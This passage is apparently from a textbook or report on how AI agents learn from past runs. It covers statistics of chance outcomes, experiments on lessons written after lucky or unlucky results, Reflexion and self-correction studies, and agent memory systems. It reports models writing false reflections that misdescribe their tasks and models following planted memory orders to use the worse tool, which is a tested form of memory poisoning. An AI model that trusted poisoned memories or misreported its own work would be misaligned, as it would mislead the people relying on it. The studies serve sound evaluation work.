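An agent comparing two tools from scratch needs many runs of each. A standard formula for the number of runs per tool is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

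Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates. The 1.96 gives a 5% chance of finding a difference when there isn't one, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For tools that work 90% and 80% of the time, the formula gives about 200 runs of each. For 90% and 60% it gives about 30, and for 90% and 85% it gives nearly 700.

Suppose one tool succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%. If an agent tries each once, both get the same result 74% of the time. The better tool looks better in 18% of cases and worse in 8%, so when the results differ, they favour the wrong tool almost a third of the time. An agent that wrote a new rule after every failure of the better tool would write about 20 rules in 200 runs, all in response to failures that were due to chance.

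### When one failure is enough

The calculation above assumes that failures are independent and that the tool's reliability stays the same. Under those assumptions, the tool with 180 successes would have to fail 101 times in a row before its estimate fell below that of a rival with 120 successes in 200 runs. But any sensible person would conclude after five failures in a row that the tool had broken, because five independent failures in a row would happen by chance only once in 100,000 attempts.

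Suppose there is a 1% chance that the tool broke before its latest run and now always fails. Otherwise, it still fails 10% of the time. After one failure, the probability that it is broken is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 9%

The chance that it works next time is then about 82%, so the agent should keep using it. After two failures in a row, there is about a 50% chance that it is broken and only a 45% chance that it works next time, so the agent should switch to the 60% tool. If the prior chance of a breakdown were above roughly 5%, one failure would be enough reason to switch.

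Sometimes a failure also reveals its cause. An error message showing that a service has permanently closed is a good reason to stop using it, however reliable it used to be. The broken sales report is similar, because its code would have shifted evening sales on every run until someone fixed it. One broken report is therefore enough to justify the lesson about searching for everything that reads a field.

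The cause also helps settle whether the agent's decision was bad. The report was part of the same product and a search would have taken little effort, so skipping it would have been a poor decision even if no customer had complained. If the report had been in another company's software, which the agent couldn't see, the same complaint could have followed a reasonable decision. The agent might still learn to ask who else uses the data, but it would have no reason to conclude it had been careless.

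### What happens when a model writes a lesson from luck

Nakayashiki tested whether lessons written by models lead to mistakes after chance results. Each of the 256 artificial situations had a recurring task, such as exporting data or sending invoices, and two tools that cost the same. A log showed how often each tool had succeeded in its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had a success rate of 80–93% and the worse one 50–70%, a gap wide enough that no single further result could reverse the ranking.

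In a scripted previous run, an agent used either the better tool (a good decision) or the worse one (a bad decision). Nakayashiki paired each choice with both a success and a temporary failure, so every situation had four versions. A model wrote a lesson from each version, using instructions from ReasoningBank, a system that stores agents' lessons for later tasks.

In a fresh session, the same model read the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, then named the tool it would call first next time. The memory item was the lesson from that run, the lesson from the same choice with the opposite result, an irrelevant fact, or an unexplained order to use the worse tool. Nakayashiki fixed and published the analysis plan before the main experiment, in which 11 models gave 90,084 valid answers.

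| Memory item | Chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance | Chose the worse tool after it succeeded by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Lesson from that run | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Lesson from the opposite result | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Order to use the worse tool | 17.6% | 12.0% |

All the models had access to the log, so the lesson gave them no new evidence about the tools. To separate the lesson's effect from that of the reported failure, Nakayashiki compared how much the previous result changed the models' choices with the lesson and with the irrelevant fact. After the better tool succeeded, models chose the worse one in 0.1% of cases with either memory item. After a reported failure, they did so in 11.6% of cases with the lesson and 0.4% with the irrelevant fact. The lesson therefore added (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence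 interval of 9.7 to 12.6.

The lesson had this effect only when models also learned that the previous run had failed. When they read the same failure-based lesson but learned that the run had succeeded, they chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time.

The added effect was 4.2 points in the half of situations where the log stated that failures were independent, one-off events, and 18.1 points in the half without that statement. When the log included the statement, choosing the worse tool was plainly a mistake. Without it, failures might reasonably suggest that the better tool had developed a fault, so Nakayashiki does not count those choices as clear errors. But the prompt also described both tools as working that day and the log as stable for months, which makes a lasting fault unlikely.

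Lucky successes had almost no such effect. When the worse tool happened to work, the lesson added only 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5. One possible reason is that ReasoningBank has different instructions for successes and failures. After a failure, the model has to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which presupposes that the agent did something wrong. Another is that, in the scripts, the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one. Nakayashiki did not test either explanation.

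Some lessons were reasonable advice that the model later misapplied. For example, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if a backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other one in the same run. In the next session, it cited that advice when it started a new run with the worse tool. Grok 4.7 wrote a lesson that was itself wrong: "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check." Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, wrote that "one failure is expected variance" and advised staying with the more reliable tool.

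### Two ways to improve the instructions

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. The first added a three-sentence note instructing the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it was not. The second used a single set of instructions for successes and failures, and allowed the model to answer that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

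| Model | Original lesson | With the note | With single instructions | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
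| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Both changes helped on average, but neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4. The single instructions look better overall. However, they differ from the original in two ways, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. Each model also read only its own lessons, so the differences between models could come from how they write lessons or how they use them.

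Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost never followed the unexplained order to use the worse tool, but they chose it because of their own lessons. A developer who tested an agent's memory only by planting bad orders would have missed this problem in both models.

Every failure in the experiment was temporary, so it never tested the improved instructions on a tool that had really broken. A model that is allowed to decide nothing needs to change might also ignore a failure that matters. The experiment also had no memory item that recorded the failure without giving advice, so some of the effect may come from reading about the failure twice.

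The experiment covers one lesson, read once, in an artificial choice between two tools. It does not show how often real agents face such choices. Real agents may also lack a reliable log to check a lesson against, and Nakayashiki did not test whether the lack of one would make the errors more common.

### Scoring how a run went as well as how it ended

Another approach is to give the agent more to learn from than success or failure. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, give each run a "trajectory quality loss", where lower is better:

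loss = (1 − *y*) + (1 − *PQ*)

Here *y* is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not. Process quality, *PQ*, is 1 for a clean run and falls towards 0 as four penalties grow:

*PQ* = exp(−length − invalid − loops − early error)

The length penalty applies to runs longer than average for the task. The next two are roughly the share of steps that were invalid and the share that repeated what the agent had just done. The last is larger when the first error occurred earlier.

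For example, suppose an agent completes a task in 20 steps, a normal length. It makes two invalid moves, the first at step 10, and does not repeat itself. The penalties are 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.5, so *PQ* is about 0.55 and the loss is 0.45. A clean success has a loss of 0. An agent that fails after 20 steps, with its only invalid move at step 18, has a loss of about 1.14.

The method also checks whether stored lessons help. The agent attempts each task several times with lessons and several times without them, and the difference in average loss estimates what the lessons contributed. This estimate, *A*, then adjusts the usefulness score *u* of each lesson:

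*u* ← (1 − *β*)*u* + *βA*

The constant *β* sets how far one comparison can move the score. Comparing groups of runs partly guards against luck, because a lesson gets no credit for a task the agent would have completed without it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average success rate was 85.3%, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier method and 58.2% without any stored experience. With Qwen3.5-Flash, the figures were 85.0%, 76.4% and 57.3%.

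These gains come from the whole system, which also shows the agent examples of successful runs. To isolate the quality signal, Zhang and colleagues removed those examples and changed how the system selected and ranked lessons. These are the success rates on familiar types of household task:

| How the system chose lessons | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Selected and ranked using trajectory quality | 91.4% | 88.1% |
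| Selected and ranked using success or failure only | 78.8% | 76.9% |
| Selected using success or failure, ranked by similarity to the task | 84.8% | 76.0% |

For DeepSeek, ranking lessons by success or failure worked worse than not scoring their usefulness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a strong model succeeds with most lessons, so a success is weak evidence of which ones helped. For Qwen, scoring by success or failure worked slightly better than no scoring.

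Trajectory quality does not solve the problem of luck, however. The formula gives every success a loss below 1 and every failure a loss of at least 1, so a lucky success always scores better than an unlucky failure. The penalties measure how smoothly the agent worked rather than whether its choices were sensible. In Nakayashiki's experiment, calling the worse tool would have incurred no penalty, because it was a valid action that took one step. The coding agent's change to the sales software could also have had a perfect score, because skipping a search makes a run shorter.

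## Reflection after a failed attempt at the same task

If a test had failed while the coding agent was still changing the sales software, the agent could have worked out why and tried again straight away. This is the simplest kind of review, because the agent learns of the failure within minutes and only has to apply the lesson to one task. The agent usually writes a reflection, a text in which it assesses its earlier attempt and sets out what to do differently.

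### The Reflexion loop

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, turned this idea into an algorithm that leaves the model's weights unchanged:

1. The agent attempts the task, with any earlier reflections in its context.
2. An evaluator, which may be a simple program or a language model, scores the trajectory. If the attempt passes, the loop ends.
3. A language model reads the trajectory, the score and the earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection.
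4. The program adds the reflection to the agent's memory, which usually holds only the latest one to three.
5. The environment returns to its starting state and the agent tries again.

In one example from ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, where there was also a lamp, then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went to desk 1, took the mug, turned on the lamp and succeeded. It still picked up the mug first, so it had been wrong to blame the order for the failure, but noting the lamp's location was useful.

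### What the evaluator knew

The original results depended on what the evaluator could find out about each attempt. The ALFWorld runs used GPT-3 and the others GPT-4.

| Benchmark | What the evaluator used | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: 134 household tasks | The game's signal that a task is complete, and a rule that ends an attempt when the agent repeats itself or takes more than 30 actions | About 75% | 97% |
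| HotpotQA: 100 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles | Whether the answer matched the correct one | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval: short Python functions | Up to six tests that the model wrote itself | 80% | 91% |
| MBPP: short Python functions | Up to six tests that the model wrote itself | 80% | 77% |

In ALFWorld, the agent without reflections could also restart after a failure, so extra attempts alone do not explain the gain. On a fifth benchmark, a simulated online shop called WebShop, the researchers stopped after four rounds because the agent was not improving.

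Only 1% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong on HumanEval, but 16% were wrong on MBPP, and the agent submitted those without trying again. Shinn and colleagues also measured the effects of tests and reflections separately on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% of them in one attempt. It still solved 60% with tests but no reflections, and only 52% with reflections but no tests, because it kept changing code that was already correct. It solved 68% with both.

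Some simple arithmetic shows why the check matters so much. Suppose each attempt is right with probability *p*, and the check accepts all correct work but also accepts wrong work with probability *q*. If the agent retries until the check accepts something, the probability that the accepted work is right is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

Suppose an agent gets each attempt right with probability *p*, and retries until a check accepts its work. The check accepts all correct work, but also accepts wrong work with probability *q*. With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.2, accepted work is correct 83% of the time, however many times the agent is willing to retry. For a harder task with *p* = 0.1, the same check gives only 36%. A good reflection can raise *p* on the next attempt, but it does not change *q*. Rejecting correct work is a milder fault, because if a check never accepts wrong work, its false alarms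 only lead to extra attempts.

### Reviewing an answer without outside feedback

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote an answer, then criticised and revised it up to four times without an outside evaluator. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, some of which people or GPT-4 judged by preference. Maths scores showed almost no gain, with GPT-4 rising from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on its own maths answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

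Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) raised the main objection to such methods in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They gave models up to two rounds of review under two conditions. In one, the program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the review once they matched. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Review that stops at the correct answer | Two rounds of review without outside feedback |
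|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school maths (GSM8K) | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, multiple choice (CommonsenseQA) | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school maths (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice (CommonsenseQA) | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |

Every model improved when the program had access to the correct answer and got worse when it did not. A user who already had the answer would have little reason to ask the model. Huang and colleagues point out that Reflexion's results on HotpotQA also relied on access to the correct answers.

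Letting an agent retry only until its answer is correct can raise its score substantially even if the review itself is useless. GPT-3.5 initially got 24.2% of CommonsenseQA questions wrong, each of which has five options. Guessing at random among the remaining options would have added about 6 points on each of the two retries, bringing its score to 87.9%. Its actual score after reviewing and retrying was 89.7%.

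Without such help, a review changes accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*f* − *as*

Here *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, *f* is the chance that the review fixes a wrong answer, and *s* is the chance that it makes a right one wrong. When GPT-4 gets 95.5% of answers right, it has about 21 right answers for every wrong one. Reviewing them all therefore helps only if the model is more than 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong. This threshold rises with accuracy, so more accurate agents have to be more selective about which answers they review.

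Some of Self-Refine's gains came from instructions for feedback that were more informative than those for the first draft. In one such task, the model had to write text that included a long list of given words, and Self-Refine raised the score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues wrote a better first instruction, a single attempt scored 82%, and reviewing that attempt lowered the score to 75%.

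Reviews also take computation that an agent could use in other ways. In a test of GPT-3.5 on school maths, several copies of the model criticised each other's answers and reached 83.0% accuracy after producing nine responses. A majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

These models are now about three years old, and the newer ones in the study lost less accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo's maths score fell from 91.5% to 90.0% after two rounds of self-review, while Llama 2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current models, but the arithmetic applies to any model that reviews its own work.

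### Checking with tools

One reply to the objection is to give the reviewer a way to get new information. In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), the model checks its answer with a search engine or by running code, writes a critique based on what it finds, and revises the answer. The table shows how often ChatGPT's answer exactly matched a correct one on three sets of factual questions.

| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
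|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without search | 51.8% | 72.9% | 32.7% |
| The same answer after a critique without search | 55.2% | 73.5% | 33.1% |
| The same answer after a critique with search | 62.0% | 75.1% | 40.3% |
| Answer with search | 52.0% | 63.7% | 39.1% |
| The same answer after a critique with search | 60.4% | 75.5% | 37.9% |

Critiques with search worked better than critiques without it on all three sets. But on HotpotQA, a model that searched before answering did nearly as well, and adding a critique slightly lowered its score, so much of the gain there may come from access to search. On the other two sets, the critique helped even when the model had already searched.

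Running code helped less in maths. ChatGPT solved 72.5% of school maths problems at first, 77.0% after a critique without running code, and 78.2% when the critique included running code. A program can run without an error and still calculate the wrong thing, just as the coding agent's change passed its tests but broke the report.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed this research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no study in which prompting alone reliably produced successful self-correction in general tasks. Models could usually improve an answer when given reliable feedback, but were poor at producing that feedback themselves. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues classify Reflexion's game and coding experiments as realistic, but its HotpotQA experiments as unrealistic because their feedback relied on the correct answers.

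Some tasks are exceptions because checking is much easier than answering. If a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each name separately. Similarly, a coding agent that lists every file that reads a field can open each one to see whether it belongs, though finding a file missing from the list is harder.

### Training a model to correct itself

Developers can also train models to review their answers better. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) began with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Before the training, it got 52.6% of competition maths problems right at first and 41.4% after reviewing its answers. The review corrected 4.6% of all the answers and changed 15.8% from right to wrong.

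Training the model on examples of successful corrections did not solve this. In one version, the share of spoiled answers rose to 19.6%. In another, which included examples where the first answer was already correct, the model stopped making useful changes and scored 55.0% on both attempts.

The SCoRe method uses reinforcement learning on the model's own pairs of attempts. The first stage rewards a better second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would write. The second rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement between them. Before this training, reviewing its answers lowered the model's maths score by 11.2 points. Afterwards, reviewing raised the score by 4.4 points and changed only 1.4% of answers from right to wrong.

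The trained model can review an answer without outside feedback, but training it required a program that could check whether answers were right. Developers have such programs for maths problems and for code with good tests, but it would be much harder to write one that identifies poor business decisions.

### Results with newer models

Developers still use the Reflexion loop. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a home-control agent that keeps at most three reflections. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) includes self-reflection among the ways agents learn.

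Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared Reflexion with ReAct, a basic method in which the agent alternates between reasoning and acting. They used three recent open-weight models and three benchmarks, one of which, ScienceWorld, consists of simulated school science experiments. The agents went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks. The researchers then froze any memory and tested the agents on other tasks.

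| Model and method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ReAct | 29.3% | 33.3% | 9.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout, Reflexion | 46.7% | 45.3% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ReAct | 70.4% | 36.0% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, Reflexion | 87.3% | 47.3% | 33.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ReAct | 72.7% | 43.3% | 44.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B, Reflexion | 98.0% | 50.0% | 44.5% |

Reflexion had the higher average in all nine comparisons, including WebShop, where the original agent had not improved, but the size of the gain varied widely. Gemma almost solved ALFWorld with Reflexion but made no measurable gain on ScienceWorld, where its average rose by 0.3 points, the equivalent of less than one of the 60 test tasks. The other two models did improve on ScienceWorld, so the benchmark alone does not explain Gemma's result.

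Wang and colleagues do not say what feedback Reflexion received or how many times it could retry a task, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from the reflections and how much from extra attempts. Because the test tasks differed from the practice tasks, the results are also better evidence about reusing memory than about retrying one task.

### When a reflection is false

A wrong reflection can mislead the agent on every later attempt. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) looked for such reflections in published logs of Reflexion agents that used GPT-3.5. The agents wrote at least one reflection on 50 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks. In 16 of those 50 tasks, at least half of the reflections after the first were near-copies of earlier ones.

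The agents wrote 121 reflections on those 16 tasks, and none named the object the task was about. One task was to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. All 14 reflections on that task were about a tomato and a microwave, although the game repeated the correct instruction at every restart.

These figures are hard to reconcile with others in the study. The study counts none of the 16 tasks as solved within ten attempts, but according to its list of attempts per task, the agents solved 12 of them within ten. An agent would be unlikely to keep completing tasks while its notes described different ones. The researchers may have matched some of the logs to the wrong tasks, which would also make the count of zero unreliable.

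Dixit and colleagues then reran the 16 tasks and erased the agent's memory before each attempt. Two tasks that had taken seven and eight attempts with reflections now took one attempt each, so in those cases the reflections may have been worse than no memory. The agent did not solve any of the other 14 in ten attempts, even without the reflections. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections but also solved only two tasks, so remembering the task correctly was not enough to complete it.

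In another test, the agent received more specific evidence. A program picked out the actions that had no effect and those that the agent had repeated, and added them to the instructions for the next reflection. Near-copies fell from 64% of reflections to 10%, and 86% now named the right object. The new instructions also restated the task, which probably accounts for much of the improvement in naming the object. The agent solved three tasks, compared with two when it had no memory.

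The kind of feedback may explain why some agents got stuck. Agents got stuck on 55 of 67 WebShop tasks, where they knew only that they had failed, and on 4 of 23 programming problems, where a failed test shows which input gave the wrong result. The two kinds of task also differ in other ways. In WebShop, 56% of the agent's reflections on the tasks where it got stuck described the mistake without giving its cause. For example, the agent wrote that it had clicked the wrong item, but not whether the size, colour or price was wrong.

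Both models in that study are old. Nakayashiki's experiment showed that current models vary widely in how well they interpret a failure.

### What a retry loop needs

The loops that work best have a reliable check, an environment the agent can reset, and a task it can repeat. With a reliable check, the agent can stop once its work is correct instead of changing it further. If the agent can reset the environment, a failed attempt wastes only time and computation. Even very specific reflections are useful when the task repeats, such as the one about the lamp on desk 1, which would be useless if the lamp moved.

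Agents in deployment often have only some of these:

| Situation | Can the agent tell that it failed? | Can it return to the starting state? | Can it attempt the same task again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household game | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code change before the merge | If a test covers the fault | Yes | Yes |
| Code change after the customer has used the report | If someone passes on the complaint | Only the code | Partly, because there is now other damage to repair |
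| Payment to the wrong account | Often only when someone complains | No | No |

Before the merge, the coding agent was in a good position to use reflection because it could run the tests, undo its edits and start again any number of times.

Irreversible actions often lack all three conditions. The agent cannot test a payment by making it and then taking it back. By the time it learns of a mistake, the situation has changed, and its task is now to recover the money. If the connection fails after the agent sends a payment, it may not know whether the payment went through, and an automatic retry could pay the supplier twice.

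Developers can recreate some of the missing conditions by having the agent rehearse in a test environment. Shinn and colleagues recommend running agent-written code in an isolated environment, but they also say that programs that interact with outside services are hard to test. The evidence on self-correction suggests that before making a real payment, the agent should compare the account number with the supplier's record rather than just reread its own draft.

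## Lessons carried over to later tasks

The coding agent will rarely change the same field in the same program twice, but it may well change other fields in other programs. A reflection on one failed attempt is little help with those changes, so the agent needs a lesson, which is a rule, warning or strategy that someone writes from past runs and keeps for later ones. The lesson has to apply to tasks that differ from the one that produced it, and it has to reach the agent when it is relevant, perhaps months later and from among hundreds of other notes.

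### Five steps from an old run to a new decision

Most systems that carry lessons forward work in five steps, and the lesson from the broken sales report could get lost at any of them:

1. A program or a person selects the trajectories to learn from. The run that broke the report looks like a success, because its trajectory ends at the merge. A system that learns from failures would skip it unless someone had attached the customer's complaint.
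2. A language model writes a lesson. "Be careful with time zones" would be true but of little use. "Before changing a field's format, find all the code that reads it" tells the agent what to do.
3. The program stores the lesson, after checking whether it repeats or contradicts an existing one.
4. When a new task starts, the program retrieves some of the stored lessons, or the agent searches for them. A search for notes about dates of birth could miss a lesson filed under sales reports.
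5. The agent acts on the lesson, or ignores it.

If the agent does no better afterwards, the final score alone does not show which step failed.

### What four systems store

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of stored experience. Raw experience is records of successful runs, which the agent can copy. Condensed experience is lessons a model writes from successes and failures. ExpeL, an early system that learns from a set of practice tasks, gives the agent both. ReasoningBank, whose instructions Nakayashiki used to study lessons written from chance outcomes, gives the agent only lessons.

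Agent Workflow Memory stores step-by-step procedures, such as how to find an order on a shopping site. Agentic Context Engineering keeps a "playbook" of short entries and edits them individually, because a model that repeatedly rewrites a whole document tends to lose detail.

| System | Learns from | Stores | Shows the agent on a later task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Successes and failures in practice | Successful trajectories and general insights | Both |
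| Agent Workflow Memory | Successes | Step-by-step workflows | Every workflow |
| ReasoningBank | Successes and failures | Short strategies and insights | The most relevant ones |
| Agentic Context Engineering | Successes and failures | Separate playbook entries | The playbook |

Agent Workflow Memory shows the agent every saved workflow, so it can't fail to retrieve one, but each success adds to what the agent has to read. Agent Workflow Memory might also have saved the coding agent's faulty change as an example to follow, because the tests had passed. ReasoningBank keeps the reading short but risks picking the wrong lessons.

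Two of the systems improved agents' success rates in their original evaluations on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites that include a shop, a forum and a map. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the published scores. Agent Workflow Memory raised the success rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.7% to 36.3% on 812 tasks, and ReasoningBank raised that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 tasks. The models and task sets differ, so the larger gain does not show that ReasoningBank is the better system. Studies of this kind also usually report a single run.

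### Anthropic's database task

*The components of agent memory* (2026) reports Anthropic's tests of how its own Claude models write and use notes. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the experiments in detail. Anthropic chose the tasks, ran the tests and sells the models, so its findings need independent support.

In one test, Claude answered a series of questions by querying a database. After each attempt, it saw the correct answer and could write a note. Every question started a new session, and only the files in a memory folder carried over. This setup let Claude record an error, propose a cause, test that explanation and save the result as a rule.

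| Model | What it kept |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Scattered files of untested guesses |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One reference document, which began to separate checked facts from unchecked ones |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Answers marked as confirmed after grading, and corrections of wrong ones |
| Claude Opus 5 | Rules with the evidence for them, earlier answers, and warnings about pitfalls |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Tested rules for answering later questions |

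Opus 5 was the first model to complete the cycle, and the two 5.5 models did too. According to 박정환 (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, a post on a Korean developers' forum, memory raised Opus 5.5's average score from 0.655 to 0.838 and Sonnet 5.5's from 0.644 to 0.833. Opus 5 started lower, at 0.564, and reached about the same level, so it gained the most of the three. Some of Opus 5's notes recorded earlier answers, and part of its gain may have come from looking those up.

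Few agents at work learn the right answer after every task, as Claude did here.

Anthropic also tested rules about what to write, one at a time. When told to record only failures, Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 lost most of the benefit of memory. A likely reason is that their notes left out what worked, so they had to rediscover it. Companies that write up incidents but never successful work may have the same problem. The Army's review, by contrast, covers what went right as well as what went wrong.

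The two Opus models did well when told only that they had a memory folder. Sonnet 4.6 needed more help, because more than half the time it answered without reading its notes first. Sonnet 5 read its notes first nine times out of ten without a reminder. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and to test its explanations, its score nearly doubled. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) gives what appear to be the same scores, 0.364 before those instructions and 0.641 after.

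### 413 files and nine files

Anthropic also compared the notes of two models playing *Pokémon Red*, a long role-playing game in which players earn badges as they progress. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and earned one badge. Claude Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus a summary file at the top, and had earned four badges.

Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, item and character. Its notes kept going out of date as the game changed, and it spent more and more of its time managing them. At around step 10,000 it began a fourth "main" memory folder. Over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine, and made no moves in the game.

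Fable 5 wrote down only what the game would not show it again. For example, it left out its position, which the screen always displays. Its summary file held its current goal, plans for upcoming battles and its own rules for using its memory. Opus 5.5 kept similarly few notes and finished the game.

Fable 5 is a much newer and stronger model and would probably have gone further with any system of notes, so the comparison doesn't show that fewer notes lead to better play. It is better evidence of how the models' judgement has changed than of how large a memory should be.

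Even Fable 5's notes were not all well founded. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, it changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded. It then wrote a rule to change the timing after three or more failures. The game decides catches partly at random, so one success is weak evidence that the timing mattered.

### Checking notes against the record

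A model writes most of its notes in the middle of a task, before it knows the outcome. Offline review, which Anthropic and others call "dreaming", is a background process that rereads past trajectories and corrects or reorganises memory.

Anthropic's clearest example comes from the same game. To reach Cerulean City, the player has to cross Mount Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A one-way drop near the entrance returns the player to the road they arrived by. Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center as a landmark, but it had wrongly noted that the centre was on the eastern side. When Claude left the centre, it decided that it had already crossed the mountain and recorded the crossing as finished.

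A few steps later Claude fell down the drop. Its navigation tool did not show the drop, so it concluded that it had walked too far west and kept the false note. In that run it fell three times, said it would stop, and carried on only because an automatic reply told it to. It then retreated to an earlier city and never reached Cerulean.

Anthropic ran an offline review on the memory folder that contained the error. Claude compared its notes with its session transcript, found the error and rewrote the note. When it resumed playing with the corrected memory, it walked straight back to Mount Moon and eventually reached Cerulean City.

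This is one note in one game, so it shows that a review can correct a false memory but not how often that happens. The correction was possible only because the transcript contained evidence that the note was wrong. An offline review of the coding agent's notes would have found nothing about the sales report unless the company had added the customer's complaint to the records.

A strong model may not need dreaming if it can search its raw logs directly. *The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026), a post on the software company Hatchery's blog, reports that strong models did no better with dreaming than with raw logs. This was also a company's own test, and it used different benchmarks.

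### Reorganising a large memory

Offline review can also build new documents. Anthropic had Opus 5 agents write a wiki covering about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company it had bought. In each session, agents added pages, merged duplicates and checked statements against the files. The researchers then scored Claude's answers to 25 questions.

| What Claude could use | Share of grading criteria met |
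|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 review sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 review sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files | 53% |
| Search and wiki together | 61% |

The combination also used about 20,000 fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) per question than search alone. However, building the wiki took 128 sessions, and 25 questions would save only about 500,000 tokens. The company would need to ask many more questions before the wiki saved more tokens than it took to build.

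Results on legal documents were mixed. On merger questions, more than half of which required facts from several files, Claude met 87% of the criteria with a wiki and 73% with search. The wiki gave no clear advantage on a task where most questions could be answered from a single file. In another case, Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a longer wiki of 203 kilobytes.

Agents that share a memory can also damage each other's work. In a simulated company purchase, agents wrote contract terms into a shared table in a wiki and overwrote one another's entries. A brief based on that wiki contained only 41 of 57 required facts. Claude then reviewed the failure and rewrote its instructions so that one agent would write a separate page for each contract and quote the terms word for word. According to Lorica, the new version captured all 57 facts.

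Anthropic advertises that several agents can share a memory store without overwriting each other. Software can prevent two agents from saving a file at the same moment, but it can't guarantee that the second agent will keep what the first one wrote.

These wikis came from company documents and contracts, not from agents' past actions. They show that reorganising a memory can make facts easier to find, which matters for lessons too, but they do not show whether an agent learns from its mistakes.

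### The same agent with its memory wiped

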